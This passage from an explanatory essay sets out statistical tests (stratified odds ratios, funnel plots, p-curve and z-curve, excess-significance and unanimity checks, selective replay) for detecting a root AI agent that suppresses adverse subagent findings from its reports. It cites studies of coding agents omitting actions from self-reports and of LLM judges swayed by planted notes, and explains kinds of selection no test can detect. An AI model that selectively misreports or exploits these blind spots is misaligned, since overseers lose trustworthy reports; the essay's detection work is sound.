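The odds of inclusion are the number of findings included divided by the number left out. They are 540/60, or 9, for favourable findings and 120/80, or 1.5, for adverse ones. The odds ratio is therefore

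$$\frac{540/60}{120/80} = \frac{9}{1.5} = 6$$

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that direction made no difference. If each finding counts as an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval here runs from about 4 to 9. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the gap, but there may be another innocent explanation.

### When quality explains the gap

Suppose that someone also rated each finding as strong or weak, according to how well the subagent did the work behind it:

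| Quality | Favourable findings included | Adverse findings included |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Strong | 513 of 540 (95%) | 57 of 60 (95%) |
| Weak | 27 of 60 (45%) | 63 of 140 (45%) |
| All | 540 of 600 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

Among findings of equal quality, the root agent included favourable and adverse ones at the same rate. The overall gap arose because 90% of the favourable findings were strong, compared with 30% of the adverse ones. Quality is a confounder here because it is related to both a finding's direction and its inclusion, which creates a misleading link between the two.

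This kind of confounding is likely even when a root agent is honest. A good root agent chooses the conclusion that the strongest evidence supports, so the adverse findings tend to be weaker. A raw odds ratio above 1 may simply mean that the root agent has good judgment.

Splitting the data into groups and comparing like with like is known as stratification. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the groups into one odds ratio. If quality group $i$ has $F_i$ favourable and $A_i$ adverse findings, $n_i$ in all, and the root agent includes $f_i$ and $a_i$ of them, the combined estimate is

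$$\text{OR} = \frac{\sum_i f_i (A_i - a_i)/n_i}{\sum_i a_i (F_i - f_i)/n_i}$$

In the example, the numerator and the denominator are both 12.96, so the odds ratio is 1 and the data no longer show a bias. They don't rule out a moderate one, though, because the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.6 to 1.7. An odds ratio of 1.7 could mean that the root agent includes 45% of weak favourable findings but only 32% of weak adverse ones.

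Stratification can also reveal a bias that is not visible in the totals. In another invented data set, the root agent includes 140 of 200 favourable findings and 140 of 200 adverse ones, or 70% of each. It includes 95 of the 100 strong favourable findings (95%) and 45 of the 100 weak ones (45%), but only 135 of the 180 strong adverse findings (75%) and 5 of the 20 weak ones (25%). Adverse findings are 20 percentage points less likely to appear at each level of quality, but the overall rates are equal because more of the adverse findings are strong.

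With several possible confounders, the groups soon become too small to compare. Logistic regression handles them together by modelling the log of the odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{favourable} + \beta_2\,\text{strong} + \beta_3\,\text{rare} + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the root agent includes a finding, and each named variable is 1 if the description fits and 0 otherwise. The odds ratio for direction, after allowing for the other variables, is $e^{\beta_1}$. In the first data set, with quality as the only other variable, $\beta_1$ is 0, and being strong multiplies the odds of inclusion by about 23. The model should include a variable for rarity because ordinary loss seems to affect rare findings more. Other variables could cover the finding's importance and the order in which the reports arrived.

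The regression should not adjust for anything the root agent decided after reading the reports. If the agent discards unwelcome reports by labelling them "unverified", adjusting for that label will hide the bias, because the omissions will appear to result from poor verification.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used ordinary linear regression to study what coding agents omit from reports on their own work. On average, a report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. In 4,796 sessions, the share of actions left out was 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, after adjusting for session length and the numbers of actions and claims. The difference was statistically clear but small, and they did not test whether the omissions favoured one conclusion.

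### Who should rate quality

This test depends on the quality ratings, so they must not come from the root agent. Suppose the 200 adverse findings in the main example were really as good as the favourable ones, with 180 strong and 20 weak. If the root agent had wrongly rated 120 of the strong ones weak because they were unwelcome, the table would be the same and the analysis would not show the bias.

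People with a stake in a judgment rate it higher when it favours them, even if they have nothing to gain from the rating. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, researchers scored the reviews of their own papers out of 7. On average, they scored reviews that recommended acceptance 1.4 points higher than reviews that recommended rejection, and the bias remained when the study compared matched pairs of reviews.

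An independent rater can also pick up the root agent's opinion from the record. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave four LLM judges tools to check whether other agents had completed their tasks, then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated, then failed the migration anyway. When the two Claude judges reversed a correct verdict, they had worked out the right answer and then deferred to the note in 67% to 75% of cases. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

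A disposition such as "Discarded: compared the copy with an outdated original" could have the same effect on a rater. Brown and colleagues found that a statement that an error was present swayed judges much more than a request to check for it. The rater should therefore not see the disposition or the final report, and should not be told that the root agent is under suspicion.

Hiding the direction of the finding is harder because it is usually part of the report. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* describes one attempted solution, a pilot at *BMC Psychology* in which reviewers provisionally accept or reject a paper on its rationale and methods before they see the results. A program could similarly give the rater the subagent's assignment and list of tool calls but blank out the results. The rater of report 11 would learn which original the subagent used and how it compared the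 records, but not that 40 were missing.

Blanking may not fully hide a finding's direction, since a subagent that finds missing records may run extra checks, which could hint at the result. The investigator can test for this by asking raters to guess each finding's direction. If they guess much better than chance, the ratings are not blind.

Studies of journals have had more trouble with blinding. *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias* assessed submitted drug trials without hiding which had been published, because hiding this would have required the editors to redact the files. According to *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source*, the study covered 472 manuscripts from eight journals, and the researchers had early problems classifying outcomes as positive or negative. A program can automatically redact the dispositions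 from a record of subagent reports.

Raters who are blind but careless cause a different problem. Suppose a rater puts 20% of the findings in the main example in the wrong quality group, whether they are favourable or adverse. The group rated strong would then show inclusion rates of about 94% for favourable findings and 77% for adverse ones, and the group rated weak would show about 80% and 50%. The combined odds ratio would be about 4, even though the root agent is neutral. These random errors don't cancel out, because they leave much of the confounding in place.

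An investigator who uses a language model as the rater should therefore compare a sample of its ratings with human ratings. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this for a model that judged whether session logs supported agents' claims. The model rated 67% of 99 claims as supported, whereas a human coder rated 36% as supported, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's ratings.

### Can an auditor tell which side was right?

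Asking an auditor whether each dropped finding was correct would be simpler than testing whether omissions favour one conclusion, but the minority is wrong in many disagreements. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three agents debated 1,754 questions. The final vote split two to one on 686 of them, and the minority was right on 175 of those, about one in four.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, which tries to identify those cases. AgentAuditor breaks each agent's reasoning into steps and merges similar steps into a tree, so agents share a branch as long as they agree. Where the branches split, a model compares the next few steps on each side and chooses the better-supported branch. The researchers also trained this model on examples with known answers so that it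 would judge the evidence instead of following the larger group.

When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, AgentAuditor chose the correct answer in 65% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 82% on AMC, a set of competition maths problems. A judge that simply read all the reasoning did so in 7% and 73% of cases, respectively. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor chose the majority's answer in 97% of cases on GSM8K and 92% on AMC.

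AgentAuditor was much less reliable on general knowledge questions. When it overrode the majority, its answer was correct only 26% of the time on MuSiQue, where questions require several steps of reasoning, and 39% of the time on TriviaQA. It still improved overall accuracy, because the majority was also wrong on most of the disputed questions, and replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy. But if an investigator used such an auditor and it reported that a root agent had dropped a correct finding, the report would usually be wrong.

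He and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-4o. After reading the full debates, it overruled the majority 164 times but was right only 70 times (43%). A small statistical classifier did better, using signs such as how often agents changed their minds and whether the minority offered new arguments. It overruled the majority 48 times and was right 39 times (81%), but it found only 22% of the cases where the minority was right. Its real precision may be lower than 81%, because the researchers tuned its threshold on the same predictions they used to score it.

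Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and a current auditor may do better, especially if it can rerun a check. But no auditor of this kind can recover a finding that no subagent made. In Yang and colleagues' tests, when the majority was wrong, none of the three agents had the correct answer in 83% of cases on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA. Zhu and colleagues describe a medical case in which all three specialists made the same mistake. Their audit did not flag it as suppression because no specialist had dissented.

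Testing whether omissions favour one conclusion avoids part of this problem, because it only requires deciding whether the subagents on both sides did comparable work, not whether the customer records were really lost.

### How many findings a test needs

Suppose that a root agent includes 90% of favourable findings and the investigator wants to detect a fall to 75% for adverse findings of the same quality. Two common requirements are a 5% risk of a false alarm if the root agent is neutral and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, known as 80% power. The number of findings needed on each side is approximately

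$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two inclusion rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With rates of 0.90 and 0.75, $n$ is 97, or about 100 findings of each kind. A fall from 90% to 85% would take nearly 700 of each.

Adverse findings are usually scarcer than favourable ones. If there are three favourable findings for each adverse one, as in the migration example, the same test needs about 76 adverse and 228 favourable findings. If each run produces three adverse findings, that takes 26 runs.

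These numbers assume that the root agent decides on each finding separately. In practice, a single decision can remove several at once, for example if it concludes that all three reports of lost records come from a faulty comparison tool. The three omissions then provide little more evidence than one. If each run contains $m$ findings of one kind and their fates have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of about

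$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured a correlation of 0.082 in omission rates between sessions from the same code repository. If findings within a run were equally correlated, a test with ten findings of each kind per run would need about 175 of each in total instead of 100. The true correlation within a run could be much higher. However, if a shortage of space reduces both inclusion rates in a run, the effect partly cancels out when the investigator compares them, so the formula may overestimate the number of findings needed.

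The analysis has to allow for the correlation too. A simple way is to calculate the gap between the two inclusion rates in each run, within the same quality group, and test whether the average gap differs from zero. Each run then counts as one observation, however many findings it contains. A regression can allow for the correlation by using standard errors clustered by run.

### What a flag means

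As with the auditor of AI-written papers, false alarms can outnumber correct flags if few root agents are selective. Suppose that 2% of root agents are selective, and that the test catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the others. Of 1,000 root agents, 20 are selective and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 that are not. The share of flags that are correct, known as the positive predictive value, is

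$$\frac{16}{16 + 49} \approx 25\%$$

If 20% of root agents were selective, the same test would be right about 80% of the time, but nobody knows the true share. Green and colleagues make a related point about medical murder. Proven cases are so rare among millions of healthcare workers that murder starts out as an improbable explanation for a cluster of deaths, although the innocent explanations may also look improbable.

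If a second test on new runs has errors independent of the first test's, it would confirm about 13 of the 16 correct flags but only two or three of the 49 false ones, so about 84% of the root agents flagged twice would be selective. But if the first false alarm arose because the adverse findings were weaker in a way the ratings didn't capture, the second test will probably repeat the mistake.

A flag should therefore lead to an investigation. When a program that traces the numbers in AI-written papers cannot verify a number, *Beyond fabrication* likewise recommends sending it to a person for review, not treating it as evidence of misconduct. Human annotators could still trace 57% to 72% of these unverified numbers to their source.

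The reviewer should first preserve the record and read the subagent reports that contain the omitted findings. Some of these findings may be in the final report in words that the matching missed. New raters should then assess the quality of the remaining findings, mixed with a sample of those the root agent included, without knowing which were omitted. If omissions still favour one conclusion, the reviewer can repeat the test on new runs under the same written rules. The most direct check is to rerun the root agent with a finding's direction reversed and everything else unchanged, which removes confounding by design.

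Users shouldn't have to wait for the outcome of this test to see the omitted findings. The company in the migration example needs to see the three reports of lost records before it moves its data, whether the root agent suppressed them, left them out by accident or had a good reason to discard them.

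## What the final reports alone can reveal

The tests above need a record of every subagent report, which most users don't have. Researchers who study publication bias have a similar problem, because they can gather the published studies on a drug but usually not the unpublished ones. They therefore look for signs of the missing results in the published ones.

Such traces appear only across many results, which could come from one long final report that lists what each subagent found or from hundreds of final reports by the same root agent. Some methods for detecting the traces need numerical estimates with a measure of their precision, while others need only verdicts such as "passed". No known study has applied any of these methods to a root agent's final reports.

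### Funnel plots and Egger's test

In an invented example, an online shop asks a root agent whether a new checkout page makes customers spend more. Each subagent analyses one region and estimates the change in spending per visit, along with a standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error due to chance. The new page makes no difference, so about half the estimates are above zero and half below, but the root agent reports only those above zero.

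If chance errors follow a normal distribution, the reported estimates will average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard errors. Subagents with large samples and a standard error of 10 cents will show an average gain of 8 cents, while those with small samples and a standard error of 40 cents will show an average gain of 32 cents. The least precise subagents will therefore seem to have found the largest gains.

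A funnel plot shows this pattern by plotting each estimate against its standard error. Without selection, precise estimates cluster around the true effect and imprecise ones scatter widely on both sides, forming an inverted funnel. In the example, the left half of the funnel is missing.

Egger's test checks for the same pattern with a regression. *Evaluating methods for testing publication bias in meta-analyses with confounding covariates* gives one version:

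$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_i + u_i + e_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is the $i$-th estimate, $s_i$ is its standard error, $u_i$ is a real difference between that study and the others, and $e_i$ is chance error. Without selection, the slope $\beta_1$ should be zero, but in the example it is about 0.8. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the result a perfectly precise study should give, and in the example it is correctly zero.

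The intercept doesn't always correct the bias this well. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, point out that selection generally makes the relationship nonlinear, so a straight line gives a biased estimate. If the new page raised spending by 20 cents, the reported estimates would average about 21 cents in the large samples and 40 cents in the small ones. A line through those two points would put the true effect at only 14 cents.

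The test also needs estimates that differ in precision. If every subagent had a standard error of 20 cents, selection would raise every region's expected result by the same 16 cents, and the reader could not tell that increase from a real gain. A root agent that splits a job evenly among its subagents will create this problem.

Even when estimates vary in precision, Egger's test needs more than a handful of them to detect selection reliably. In the example, it would detect the selection about half the time with five reported estimates at each of the two precision levels, and about 80% of the time with ten at each. Few final reports list twenty separate estimates of the same effect.

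Asymmetry can also have an innocent cause. Andrews and Kasy's analysis of the test assumes that the true effect is unrelated to the standard error. That assumption fails if, say, the shop's small regions have more first-time customers, who really do respond to the new page. *Quantitative phenotype analysis to identify, validate and compare rat disease models* also warns that subgroups with different true effects, or chance alone, can distort a funnel.

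A lack of asymmetry doesn't prove full reporting either. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments whose results varied far more than chance would explain. They found no evidence of publication bias but could not rule it out. They argued that such bias was unlikely to explain their pooled result, in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, because journals would probably favour experiments in which the combination did better.

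Success rates, which agents often report, are also a problem because the standard error of a percentage depends on the percentage itself. The two can therefore be related even when no results have been left out. *Prevalence of Spina Bifida among Newborns in Africa* describes Egger's test as less reliable for proportions below 5% or above 95%. The share of records that survive a database migration, for example, would normally be above 95%.

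Egger's test needs each estimate and its standard error. When agents analyse data, developers could tell the root agent to list both, because a sentence such as "spending rose in most regions" contains neither.

### Trim and fill

Sue Duval and Richard Tweedie proposed a method in 2000 that estimates how many results are missing from the thin side of a funnel. The analyst calculates a weighted average, ranks all $n$ estimates by their distance from it in either direction, and adds up the ranks of those above it. If that sum is $T$, the estimated number of missing results is

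$$L_0 = \frac{4T - n(n+1)}{2n - 1}$$

In a symmetrical funnel, $L_0$ is about zero. Otherwise, the analyst trims that many of the most extreme estimates, recalculates the average and repeats the steps until $L_0$ stops changing. The analyst then puts the trimmed estimates back and adds a mirror image of each on the other side.

Suppose a final report lists precise estimates of −10, 0 and 10 cents, with standard errors of 5 cents, and imprecise ones of 30, 40 and 50 cents, with standard errors of 20 cents. The root agent left out three more imprecise estimates, of −30, −40 and −50 cents. The precise results dominate the average, which is about 2 cents. The four estimates above it have ranks 2, 4, 5 and 6, so $T$ is 17 and $L_0$ is 26/11, or about 2.4. The method fills in two results, one fewer than the root agent left out.

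Trim and fill needs the same data as Egger's test and has the same main weakness. If small regions really respond more strongly, it will fill in results that never existed. A user who knows how many subagents ran does not need it, because they can count the missing reports by subtraction.

### Selection models

A selection model describes how the chance of publication depends on the result. Larry Hedges published an influential version in 1992, and Andrews and Kasy showed how to estimate that chance under weaker assumptions. If studies of an effect $\theta$ would produce results with distribution $f^*(x \mid \theta)$, and a result $x$ has probability $p(x)$ of publication, the published results follow

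$$f(x \mid \theta) = \frac{p(x)}{E[p(X^*) \mid \theta]}\, f^*(x \mid \theta)$$

where $X^*$ is a study's result before selection. In Andrews and Kasy's running example, a journal publishes every statistically significant result but only one in ten of the others. The formula then gives significant results ten times the weight of the rest.

One way to estimate $p(x)$ is to compare studies of differing precision, as Egger's test does. This again requires that the true effects be unrelated to the standard errors. The other way is to repeat the published studies. If nobody selected the originals, a significant original with a non-significant repeat should be as common as the reverse. An excess of the former reveals selection, and for any two results $a$ and $b$,

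$$\frac{f(b, a)}{f(a, b)} = \frac{p(b)}{p(a)}$$

where the original result comes first in each pair. Andrews and Kasy applied this to replications in experimental economics and psychology, and estimated that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones. For studies of minimum wages, where they had no replications, they compared studies of differing precision. Significant findings of job losses were about three times as likely to appear as non-significant results.

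Both approaches estimate only relative probabilities. If a journal halved its chance of publishing every kind of result, the published results would have the same distribution. A selection model can therefore estimate the selection ratio, which is how much more likely favourable findings were to appear than adverse ones, but not how many findings a root agent dropped.

The replication approach may suit agents better than science, because repeating a subagent's analysis takes little effort. The shop could take every gain mentioned in a year of final reports and have someone else estimate it again on fresh data. If the original estimates were consistently larger than the new ones, the root agent or its subagents probably selected which results to report. The shop would need many pairs of estimates, and the repeats would have to be independent of the root agent and reported in full.

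### The p-curve and the z-curve

Some methods need only p-values. They were designed to detect p-hacking, in which a researcher tries several analyses and reports one with a low p-value. The p-curve uses only significant results (p-values below 0.05), on the assumption that researchers hide an unknown number of the others. If there is no real effect, significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. A real effect makes them cluster near 0, and p-hacking can make them cluster just below 0.05.

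The original 2014 version of the test divides each of the $K$ significant p-values by 0.05 and combines them:

$$-2\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{p_i}{0.05}$$

Without a real effect, this follows a chi-squared distribution with $2K$ degrees of freedom. The 2015 version uses a different sum:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p_i}{0.05}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A strongly negative total suggests that selective reporting cannot explain all the findings.

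*On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (Morey and Davis-Stober, 2025) recommends against using these tests. In one example, three studies have results 4, 3.4 and 1.964 standard errors from zero. The 2015 version gives a p-value of 0.048, so the set passes. Rounding 1.964 to 1.96 raises the p-value to 0.198, and the set fails. This happens because $\Phi^{-1}$ grows without limit as a study's p-value approaches 0.05, so one borderline result can cancel any amount of strong evidence.

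They also object that users often treat a pass as a seal of quality for a whole field, when strictly it means only that at least one study in the set has a real effect. In a review of 186 papers that cited the 2015 version, 84% of the p-curves passed.

Simonsohn, who helped develop the method, accepts in *P-curve works in practice* (2025) that the flaws exist but argues that they rarely matter. He simulated sets of about ten studies and added a result with a p-value of 0.04988, which a typical weak study would produce about once in 2,500 attempts. The test's chance of detecting a real effect fell by 0.1 to 5 percentage points. The p-curve software also shows how the answer changes without the most extreme results.

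Simonsohn defends the 2015 formula because it gives more weight to several moderately strong results than to a single extreme one. Five p-values of 0.01 give a combined p-value of 0.03 with the 2015 formula and 0.097 with the original. One p-value of 0.000001 and four of 0.045 give 0.68 with the 2015 formula and 0.012 with the original. His preference seems sensible for agents, since a single extreme result may come from a subagent's programming error.

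The two sides also disagree about the p-curve's estimate of average power, the chance that a study would detect the effect it looked for. According to Replication Index's *is z curve just another p curve* (2026), the p-curve predicted that 91% of the replications in a large psychology project would succeed, but only 36% did. Simonsohn blames such errors on a few studies with extremely high power, and says the estimate is off by only about 1% when power varies in more ordinary ways.

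Replication Index is the blog of Ulrich Schimmack, who co-developed a rival method, the z-curve, for sets of studies that vary in power. It converts each significant p-value into a distance from zero in standard errors, then fits a mixture of groups with different power. If group $j$ makes up a share $w_j$ of the significant results and has power $\pi_j$, the share of all studies that should have been significant is

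$$\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j / \pi_j}$$

Suppose half of the significant results come from studies with 80% power and half from studies with 20% power. The formula gives 32%, so 100 significant results should come with about 210 non-significant ones. If a root agent's final reports contain 100 significant results and only 20 non-significant ones, many non-significant results are probably missing. Replication Index's *A Better P-Curve* (2025) favors the z-curve for judging sets of significant results.

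Root agents that direct data analysis could accumulate enough p-values for either method. But both methods were designed for researchers who want significant results, and a root agent may select results only by their direction. If it hides a highly significant drop in spending and reports every gain in full, the p-values for the gains will show no sign of the omission.

### Selection that leaves no trace

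*Detecting p-hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2019) shows how p-values must be distributed without p-hacking, under fairly general conditions. Smaller p-values must be at least as common as larger ones, with no sudden jumps in frequency. For the usual tests of an average or a regression coefficient, there are also limits on how steeply the frequency can fall as p-values increase.

In *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022), Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich then measured how often tests based on these rules detect p-hacking. Their simulations, with 5,000 p-values before any selection for publication, compared two kinds of researcher. One stops at the first significant result, which often leaves a jump at 0.05. The other tries every analysis and reports the smallest p-value, which shifts the whole curve smoothly to the left. Tests for jumps or humps had no power against the second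 strategy, however many researchers used it. Only tests of the upper limits could detect it, and only in some settings where many researchers used it and true effects were small or absent. The original p-curve formula had essentially no power against any form of p-hacking they studied.

When journals also rejected 90% of non-significant results, the tests of the upper limits became much more powerful. This is mildly encouraging for anyone checking a root agent, because dropping a report resembles a journal rejecting a result. The gain in power also means a positive test can't show whether the root agent dropped results or its subagents p-hacked them.

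Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, proved that no examination of the reported statistics can detect some kinds of selection. His simplest case fits a root agent that orders every check twice and reports the better result. Let the true effects follow a standard normal distribution $Z_1$, and let the two checks have independent errors $Z_2$ and $Z_3$, all measured in standard errors. The reported results are then distributed as

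$$Z_1 + \max(Z_2, Z_3)$$

An honest root agent would produce exactly the same distribution if the true effects followed $\max(Z_2, Z_3)$ and each check had a single error $Z_1$. The average true effect is 0.56 standard errors in the honest case and zero in the selective case. A reader who has only the reported results cannot distinguish the two cases, even with a million results.

Another of his examples is even closer to selective aggregation. An editor calculates from each result the probability that the true effect exceeds some threshold, then publishes the result with that probability. The published results look exactly like honest reports from a field in which every true effect exceeds the threshold. A root agent would follow much the same rule if it included findings according to how strongly they convinced it of its conclusion.

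Faridani also explains why tests miss selection that is detectable in principle. If true effects vary, a slightly different mix of effects can look almost the same in the results as a small amount of selection. He proposes a test that will find every detectable kind of selection given enough data. The test found distortions in all four research designs he examined among 19,155 results from leading economics journals, but none in 17,680 results from large medical trials. Because his proofs show that some kinds of selection can't be detected, the medical result is weak evidence of honest reporting.

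### Too many favourable verdicts

Most subagents return verdicts, such as "no records lost", so the methods above have nothing to analyse. John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos proposed a test in 2007 that can work with verdicts. It compares the number of significant studies in a set, $O$, with the number that the studies' power would lead one to expect, $E$. For $n$ studies, the test statistic is

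$$\chi^2 = \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} + \frac{(O-E)^2}{n-E}$$

When applied to agents, the test counts favourable verdicts instead of significant results, and $E$ is the sum of each subagent's probability of returning a favourable verdict. Suppose a root agent carries out 20 tasks with ten subagents each, and each subagent has a 0.8 probability of returning a favourable verdict. The expected number of favourable verdicts is 160 out of 200. The final reports list 184, because 12 of them describe unanimous support and the other eight describe eight favourable verdicts out of ten. The test statistic is 18, and chance alone would produce a higher value only about once in 45,000 times.

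The unanimous reports look even more suspicious by themselves. If the subagents are independent, all ten will be favourable in

$$0.8^{10} \approx 10.7\%$$

of tasks. The probability of at least 12 unanimous tasks in 20 is then about 1 in 8 million.

Both calculations depend on the independence of the subagents, and verdicts on the same task are rarely independent. If a database is easy to migrate, nearly every check will pass, and if it is full of corrupt records, many will fail. Subagents that run on the same model can also make the same mistakes. The beta-binomial distribution allows for this by giving each task its own probability of a favourable verdict, drawn at random around the average. If two verdicts on the same task have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability that all ten are favourable is

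$$\prod_{i=0}^{9} \frac{\alpha + i}{\alpha + \beta + i}, \qquad \alpha = 0.8\left(\tfrac{1}{\rho} - 1\right),\quad \beta = 0.2\left(\tfrac{1}{\rho} - 1\right)$$

The average stays at 0.8 in every row of this table:

| Correlation between verdicts | Unanimous support in one task | At least 12 unanimous tasks in 20 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 11% | 1 in 8 million |
| 0.2 | 32% | 0.8% |
| 0.39 | 47% | 16% |
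| 0.5 | 54% | 37% |

At a correlation of 0.5, 12 unanimous tasks would not be surprising. Correlation also weakens the test for excess significance. With ten verdicts per task, a correlation of 0.5 multiplies the variance of the total by 5.5, which reduces the test statistic from 18 to about 3.3 and raises the p-value to about 7%.

The other input, the figure of 0.8, is just as hard to obtain. Medical researchers calculate power from an assumed effect, and if they take that effect from published studies, selective publication has already inflated it. An estimate taken from final reports would have the same flaw, so an investigator would need to run similar subagents separately to learn how often they return favourable verdicts. Even then, that rate could differ from the rate in the final reports because the root agent's tasks were easier.

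### How closely models' errors agree

Several studies have measured how correlated language models' errors are, mostly by giving the models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had made them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

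The usual measure is the correlation between errors, ρ, where 0 means that one model's errors do not help predict another's and 1 means that they always err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine models that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Dividing the number of judges $n$ by $1 + (n-1)\rho$, the same factor that applies to correlated findings within a run, Kohli calculates that the nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were correct, compared with the 99.99% that independent judges of the same quality would have achieved.

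Newer models are no more independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, and found average correlations of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. It also found that the average correlation between pairs understates how often all the models fail together. In a larger group of 67 models, all of them missed 5.2% of a set of maths problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the correlations. This result rests on only 17 problems. The table above may therefore understate how often honest subagents agree.

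Subagents in one system often run on the same model. The most relevant evidence on how much their errors overlap is *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (November 2026), for which Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two different models. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. By Kohli's formula, ten subagents with a correlation of 0.906 are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones.

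Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that if two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, both will accept the same false claim at the rate

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The average correlation between the models' text answers was 0.25. When claims were judged from the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, using models from different families instead of the same one lowers the rate at which both accept the same false claim from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the models' errors were independent, the rate would be 4%.

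These figures come from models that answered identical questions. The subagents in the migration example each test different records with real tools, so their mistakes should be less correlated. But subagents that read the same sources can agree without adding much evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had a model read the same synthetic document repeatedly, and its errors in extracting the evidence had a correlation of 0.72. When the analysis treated every report as independent, its intervals contained the true value 94% of the time with a single report, but only 26% with 32 reports from the same source.

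Bara also proves that the text of the reports is generally not enough to distinguish repetition from independent support, because either can produce identical reports. A user therefore can't work out the correlation from a statement that ten subagents agreed, and without the correlation, the unanimity calculation could give anything from 1 in 8 million to more than 1 in 3.

### When unanimity weakens the evidence

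Even without a reliable test for suppression, a reader can ask how far to trust a unanimous report. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) shows that, past a certain point, more agreement can lower confidence. In its example of a police line-up, each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If a flaw in the procedure leads 90% of witnesses to choose the suspect regardless of guilt, and this happens in one line-up in 10,000, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Long runs of agreement are so rare in a fair line-up that a flawed procedure becomes the more likely explanation.

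Gunn and colleagues cite an ancient Jewish law as a precedent. If all the judges of the Sanhedrin, 23 in ordinary capital cases, found a defendant guilty, the court had to acquit him.

A root agent that hides adverse reports is a similar hidden fault, since it produces unanimity whether or not the conclusion is true. Suppose a migration is as likely to be safe as unsafe. An honest check comes back clean 80% of the time if the migration is safe and 30% of the time if it is not, and the checks are otherwise independent. In 1% of cases, the root agent shows only clean checks whatever the subagents found. After $n$ clean checks and no others, the probability that the migration is safe is

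$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.8^n + 0.01}{0.99\,(0.8^n + 0.3^n) + 0.02}$$

This gives:

| Clean checks in a unanimous report | Probability that the migration is safe |
| :- | :- |
| 1 | 72% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 5 | 96% |
| 12 | 89% |
| 20 | 68% |

Because of the 1% risk of suppression, a report of twelve clean checks should reassure the company less than a report of five. Without that risk, the probability would rise to more than 99.99% by the twelfth check.

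The effect depends on how often honest checks disagree. If a safe migration passed each check 99% of the time, twelve clean results would be normal, and the probability that it was safe would be about 99%. The effect is also weaker when the subagents' results are correlated, because they will often agree without any suppression. Unanimity is most suspicious when the checks are noisy and independent, for example when subagents review the same contract with different methods and usually raise at least one objection.

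## Rerunning the root agent and planting known findings

An investigator can reset a root agent, change one input and have it make the same decision hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with a human scientist. The most developed method of this kind was designed for AI agents that analyse data, and it needs several changes before it can detect selective aggregation.

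### Selective replay

*Inference after coding agents* introduces selective replay, which estimates how far an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. Suppose an agent tries several analyses of a dataset and reports one of them, with a p-value of $u$. The p-value can be taken at face value if the agent would have reported that analysis whatever it showed, but it overstates the evidence if the agent chose the analysis because it came out well.

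The method has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data. In most of the paper's simulations, each was a tenth of the size of the full dataset.
2. Run the agent's code for the reported analysis on every subsample. Those with a p-value of $u$ or lower form the "tail" and the others form the "body".
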